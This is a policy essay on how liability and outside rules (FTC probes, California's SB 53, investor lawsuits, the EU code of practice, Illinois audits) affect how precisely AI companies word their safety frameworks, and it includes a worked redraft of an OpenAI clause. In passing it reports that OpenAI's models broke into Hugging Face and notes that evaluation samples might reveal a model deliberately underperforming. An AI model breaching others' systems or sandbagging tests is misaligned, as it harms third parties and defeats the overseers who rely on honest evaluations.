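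The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan says the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

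The July breach of Hugging Face can't have violated the Joint Commitment, because the companies hadn't signed it yet. The FTC could still compare the companies' earlier statements, in their frameworks or advertising, with what they did. It can also subpoena the internal messages needed to test promises worded as "we believe" or "we judge".

It is less certain how far the FTC wants to go. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid, and under his leadership the agency later cancelled the order against Rytr. That dispute was about unfairness, the other half of the ban. An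 unfairness case doesn't need a broken promise, so vague wording wouldn't protect a company whose model had seriously harmed people. Under Ferguson's reading, though, the FTC would usually have to wait for harm to occur before acting.

States have similar laws and have used them more readily. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers by promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reported that Texas has made similar claims under its own deceptive practices law. OpenAI defended its safeguards in response to both. The allegations are unproven and concern harm to ChatGPT's users more than the catastrophic risks in safety frameworks. But the courts may have to decide whether "safe" is a factual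 claim when an AI company uses it in advertising.

### Puffery and Anthropic's share prospectus

Investors can sue a company whose misleading statements cost them money, but not over puffery, which is a statement too general for a court to treat as a factual claim, such as "We take safety seriously." Courts have often treated codes of conduct as puffery. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of the ethics code the company had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim. The court treated the code as aspirational rather than as a claim that everyone at the company followed it, and noted that listed companies effectively have to adopt such a code.

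An AI company could make that last argument too, since SB 53 makes safety frameworks compulsory. But the argument is weaker here, because SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework and bans misleading statements about whether it has. A framework that contains test scores and deadlines is also harder to dismiss as aspiration.

Safety statements are legally riskier for a company when they include specific factual claims. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that Massey had misled them by describing safety as its priority and publishing false injury rates. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the statements were false, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. The case got much further than the one about Hewlett-Packard's code.

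Anthropic now has to describe its safety practices to investors. It registered to sell shares on 26 October 2026 in a 335-page filing, nearly a third of which covers risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Anthropic was thus warning investors not to rely on the adequate safeguards that a safety framework might promise.

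Such warnings make it harder for an investor to argue that Anthropic presented its models as safe. The warnings wouldn't protect the company if it already knew that a safeguard had failed. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

US law also makes a company liable for materially false statements in the document it files to sell shares, even if the mistake was innocent, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to leave out firm promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic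 announced that it was delaying a model and taking several other steps alone. Its plans may have changed, or it may have promised investors less than it already expected to do.

### Does liability make promises vaguer?

If a company is liable only for breaking its own written commitments, it can lower its legal risk by promising less or by making its promises harder to apply. For example, suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, and a court would always find a breach if the promise were precise but only one time in ten if it were vague. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If each early release counts as a single violation, the expected penalty is at most $300,000 (0.3 × $1 million) with the precise wording and $30,000 with the vague wording.

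The vague wording saves the company up to $270,000, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million. A penalty that small doesn't explain much of the vagueness, and it wouldn't make a company delay an important model either. Investors' lawsuits could matter far more. CBS News reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 1 percent fall in its shares would wipe out $10 billion, or 10,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Shareholders could recover only losses that a misleading statement had caused, but even a small part of that sum would give a company reason to word its commitments carefully. Under the puffery rule, that means keeping them general.

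Vague wording has legal risks too, especially after a disaster. A jury that knows 60 people have died may find it hard to call a company's safeguards "adequate", however sensible they seemed beforehand. A company that promised and managed to block 99 of 100 listed requests could defend itself with its test results. Liability might therefore lead a company to be precise about tests it expects to pass, as Schwartz and Scott's theory implies, and vague about the rest.

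SB 53 also makes it harder to loosen a framework quietly. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban on misleading statements should cover it. If the company says it dropped a test for scientific reasons, but its emails show that the model was about to fail, the attorney general has a case that doesn't depend on how vague the new text is. But the company can publish its reasons after the change takes effect, and the law doesn't require the reasons to be good. The requirement also doesn't address frameworks that were vague from the beginning.

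Weakening a written commitment can also damage a company's reputation. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute criticised four of them for retreating from promises to pause. Anthropic must have expected some criticism of this kind, but it still dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026.

A company may also limit its liability by keeping its voluntary policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with SB 53, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. This might not work, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls it. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy meets that definition, and the company would reply that it had published a different document to comply with the law. Even if a court agreed with the company, the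 ban on misleading statements would still apply to the company's statements about its voluntary policy, because the ban covers statements about its management of catastrophic risk in general.

No one has proven that frameworks became vaguer after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's February rewrite is the most suggestive case because of its timing, but the company attributed the rewrite to competition, and some of its later versions made definitions clearer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can't be compared before and after the law, since its latest version appears to date from April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's index covers the first months after the law took effect, but it didn't test whether the law changed the wording.

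A fair test of whether SB 53 makes companies' promises harder to apply would compare successive frameworks from developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold with those from developers below it, which the law doesn't require to follow their frameworks. The comparison would need to start before the law took effect in January 2026, because companies knew its requirements from September 2025 and could have revised their texts early. If only the larger companies' promises became harder to apply, the law would be a likelier cause than changes in the science, which affect both groups. But so few developers publish frameworks that one company's rewrite could decide the result.

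## Which outside constraints could make the promises more precise?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, while a drafting constraint governs the text itself by having someone outside the company decide what the framework must contain, who interprets it or how the company may change it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines several such constraints, and Illinois will add yearly audits from 2028.

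### Prescribed content

The European code is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By August 2026, 21 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed all of it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not listed as a signatory.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) covers only the most advanced models. It requires a company's framework to define and justify risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and to outline the safeguards for each. The framework must also cover when the company will run extra tests during development, who is responsible for managing risk, whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision to go ahead, and how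 the company will update it.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level | Where each tier starts and how to measure it |
| Forecasts | The company must estimate when it will pass the highest tier it has reached so far | Whether to give a range of dates or probabilities |
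| Going ahead | Only if the risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin | What is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether it is reasonably likely that its model was involved |

Suppose one company sets a tier at the point where a model helps beginners complete two more steps out of ten in making a weapon, and another sets it at five more steps. Both tiers are measurable, and the second company has to justify its choice, but the chapter sets no maximum that would rule it out.

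The glossary defines "appropriate", which the chapter uses often, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. That excludes a safeguard with no connection to the danger, but people can still disagree about whether a filter that stops 90 percent of attacks is suitable. Companies may also express risk estimates in words such as "moderate". The glossary is much more exact about the outside attackers that a company's security must take into account. It describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

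Prescribing what a framework must cover therefore does more to add missing clauses than to clarify vague ones. This is still useful, since many of the low scores in SaferAI's assessment were for subjects the frameworks didn't mention.

### Standard forms

A regulator can also prescribe the layout and some of the words. American banks can use a model privacy notice with a table of seven reasons for sharing customers' data. For each reason, the bank must say whether it shares the data by answering yes or no, without the option of "where appropriate".

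Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a method to test whether government-mandated disclosures are less ambiguous than those companies write for the market. They sorted vague wording into types, such as modal verbs ("may") and loose quantities ("some"), and used software to score how vague website privacy policies were relative to one another. They compared the scores with two benchmarks, one of them standard financial privacy notices. Their method measures wording rather than conduct, and a standard notice could score well simply because officials wrote most of its sentences.

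Offering companies a good model to follow may not be enough. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) examined 249 policies and found that only 27 percent claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. The policies that did were generally inconsistent with its requirements.

Clearer wording may also make little difference to ordinary readers. *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (Strahilevitz and Kugler, 2016) reports two experiments in which large samples of Americans were shown either vague or explicit excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Many people read closely, but those who saw the explicit wording didn't reach different judgments from those who saw the vague wording. If readers of safety frameworks are similar, a standard form would mainly help auditors, journalists and officials.

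The European code's transparency chapter includes a standard form, but its safety chapter lists subjects to cover instead. A form for safety frameworks could have one row for each threshold, with boxes for the test, the pass mark, the number of attempts, the decision-maker and any exceptions. Readers could easily spot empty boxes and compare companies line by line. However, a form suits the risks its designers knew about, and a company can always fill a box with a reference to another section instead of a specific answer.

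### An outside interpreter

Companies that sign the European code accept that its safety chapter must be read in line with guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. An outside interpreter can make a vague word more precise over time, as courts do with vague terms in commercial law.

The chapter is already written to reduce the need for interpretation. It requires companies to "clearly define" who manages risk, and describes one arrangement that is presumed to be good enough. Among other things, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A company that chooses another arrangement has to argue that it is clear. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified this measure as the part of its commitment that most needed clarification,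 and added a detailed checklist.

The European Commission was lenient in the code's first year, which began on 2 August 2025. In one set of answers, it wrote that if signatories didn't fully implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments", but would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. On another page, it wrote that the office would "not necessarily" consider such companies in breach. This is weaker than the first version, which is close to a promise, because it lets the office decide case by case. Both versions excused slow implementation in good faith, but neither settled what "appropriate" means.

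The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules with fines on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

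The main weakness is that much of this interpretation may stay private. The AI Office receives each framework without redactions, but companies need only publish a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If the office tells one company that its safety margin is too narrow, other companies and the public may never find out.

### An outside auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

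Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) writes that it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit of the act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins summarise the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase that is also vague. A company that kept 38 of its 40 promises might pass, unless one of the two broken promises was to hold back a dangerous model.

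An auditor can test some clauses easily. If a framework promises an evaluation every three months, the auditor can check the dates. If the company promises to release only models whose risk it judges acceptable, the auditor can look for a judgment signed before the release, but that shows only that somebody made a decision.

A promise of "adequate safeguards" is harder to audit because the auditor needs a criterion for "adequate". The auditor could use the company's internal criterion, if it has one, and check that staff applied it consistently. It could also compare the safeguards with those of other developers, although the whole industry may be careless. If it relies on its own opinion instead, the meaning of the promise depends on who does the audit. The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois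 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards can guide how an auditor gathers evidence, but they are unlikely to specify how many attacks a filter should stop.

Audits could still make the wording more precise. The auditor must describe the developer's compliance and make recommendations, so it could report a clause as untestable and suggest a definition. The law also has rules for publishing the report, so customers and officials could see whether the company ignored the advice. But the company hires the auditor, and an auditor that called too many clauses untestable might lose the contract. The law's conflict-of-interest checks may reduce this pressure without removing it.

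### Responsible Care, a code without outside checks

The chemical industry's experience suggests that shared promises may achieve little without outside checks. The main American chemical trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after accidents such as the one at Bhopal had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, including "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". The programme didn't specify how large the reduction had to be, so a company could count using less office paper as a reduction in waste. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

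In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and gave the most dangerous chemicals more weight. For each facility, they calculated whether it polluted more or less than facilities of the same size in the same industry.

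Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members after the programme began. That gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. They found no evidence in either analysis that it made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period.

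The study covered toxic emissions but not accidents or worker safety, and Responsible Care members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. The programme had both vague targets and no penalties, so the study can't separate their effects. King and Lenox emphasised the lack of penalties. They contrasted the programme with a nuclear industry body backed by a government regulator, and suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

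Responsible Care has since added third-party audits, and nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo them, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it doesn't compare members with other companies, so it's unclear from this figure whether the audits helped.

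### Notice and reasons for changes

Under the European code, a company must list the changes in each new version of its framework and explain how and why it made them. The AI Office must receive the new text within five business days of its approval. The company must also assess its framework at least once a year after release and list any times it failed to follow the text, though it will find few such failures if the framework is vague.

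Like SB 53, the code doesn't require the company to announce a change in advance, and "we clarified our approach" may count as a reason for the change. A stronger rule would require 30 days' notice and apply looser wording only to models whose testing starts after the change. The company could still tighten its rules immediately. However, it might have to keep using a test it knows is faulty on a model already in testing, unless an outside evaluator agreed to an exception.

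### Reading unclear text against its drafter

A law could require ambiguous wording in a safety framework to be interpreted against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. A company could also adopt this principle voluntarily by adding a sentence such as "If a clause has two reasonable readings, we will follow the one that requires more safeguards." In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, this sentence would have favoured the critics' stricter reading.

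The rule takes little effort to adopt and gives the company a reason to find ambiguities before its critics do. It is much less useful for vague terms. "Sufficiently minimize" allows a continuous range of readings of how much risk may remain, rather than two distinct ones, and always choosing the strictest would forbid every release. The rule could also lead companies to promise less or to add exceptions to each promise. Someone outside the company also has to decide whether the second reading is reasonable.

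It fits the European code less well because outside experts wrote that text. The safety chapter tells readers to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. This may often favour the stricter reading, though a company could argue that a safeguard that wastes its researchers' time doesn't serve that purpose.

### The disputed OpenAI clause, redrafted

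This invented version of the clause adopts OpenAI's reading that a model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. The new wording therefore clarifies the duty without changing the policy.

1. "This clause covers any model that we rate High in cybersecurity, or can't rule out as High, if it also has long-range autonomy. We will put the safeguards in Annex C in place before more than 100 staff can use such a model."
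2. "A model has long-range autonomy if it completes at least 4 of the 20 tasks on List A without human help, with five attempts at each. Each task takes a skilled professional about 40 hours."
3. "The outside evaluator named in Annex B runs the test and decides the result."
4. "The evaluator will report within 20 business days of receiving the model. Until then, no more than 100 staff may use it."
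5. "If no valid test exists, or the result is late, we will treat the model as having long-range autonomy."

OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, so the fifth sentence would have required the safeguards before wide internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, even under OpenAI's own reading. If a valid test later showed that the model completed only three tasks, the requirement would end.

| Addition | What it costs |
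|---|---|
| Defined trigger | A dangerous model with 90 users falls outside the clause |
| Named test | Confirming the task lengths takes at least 800 hours of skilled work (20 × 40), and the tasks may leak |
| Outside decision-maker | Another organisation gets access to an unreleased model, and it may make mistakes |
| Deadline | Wide internal use may wait four weeks, or the evaluator may rush |
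| Default | Some harmless models get expensive safeguards |

The cautious default is probably the most valuable addition, and the one a company would most resist. Suppose nobody can test ten models for autonomy, and two of them have it. Safeguards cost 5 per model, and leaving them off an autonomous model causes an average loss of 50. Protecting all ten models then costs 50, half the loss from protecting none. The default is cheaper overall if the average loss is above 25. But the company pays for the safeguards, while much of the loss may fall on other people, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

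The cautious default also gives the company a reason to develop a test. A perfect test would let it protect only the two autonomous models, at a cost of 10, so the test would be worth up to 40 to the company. Under the opposite default, a test could only add to its costs.

The European code is milder when outside evaluators are unavailable. A company that searches early and can't find qualified ones may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This avoids stopping a release because evaluators are busy, but it gives the company less reason to help create more of them.

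### Ageing, gaming and capture

Precise rules go out of date. The 40-hour tasks in the redrafted clause might separate models well this year but be easy for all of them next year, and then every model with High cyber capability would need the safeguards. The opposite error is more dangerous, since a new kind of model might fail the tasks but still be able to run an attack.

Correcting such errors in the European code could be slow. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, but signatories must agree to any new text, and they can withdraw at any time. This is one reason to keep numbers out of a shared code and put them in each company's framework. The framework could also give each test an expiry date. If List A lapsed after 12 months and the company hadn't replaced it, the cautious default would apply, so the company would no longer benefit from delay.

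Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good. The European code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples might reveal that a model was deliberately underperforming.

Repeated testing is a simpler way to game a rule. Suppose a model's safeguards are too weak, but because results vary from run to run, it has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test each time. A company that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 67 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the number of runs and require the company to report all of them. Vague rules have the same problem, because a company that promises "adequate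 testing" can also report only its best run, and nobody could show that it had exceeded a limit.

The European code also shows the risk that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The European Commission gave AI developers separate workshops with these experts because the code was mainly addressed to developers. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Civil society groups could often only react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU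 AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

Better access doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. Drafters need some of what developers know about their models. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and it was not among the signatories a year after the code's publication. But the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made the text less measurable in at least one way by dropping key performance indicators, although it made the reporting commitments more specific.

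Schwartz and Scott's theory predicts that a dominant group will obtain clear rules in its own favour, whereas the campaigners complained mainly of weaker rules. Both could happen in one text, because companies might prefer an exact exemption in one place and the word "appropriate" in another. For example, the chapter's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can already download. The exemption doesn't show that a company asked for it, because there is an obvious justification for it, which is that a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. If the Commission published the companies' comments beside each change, outsiders could check which clauses became vaguer, or more convenient for companies, after a company objected.
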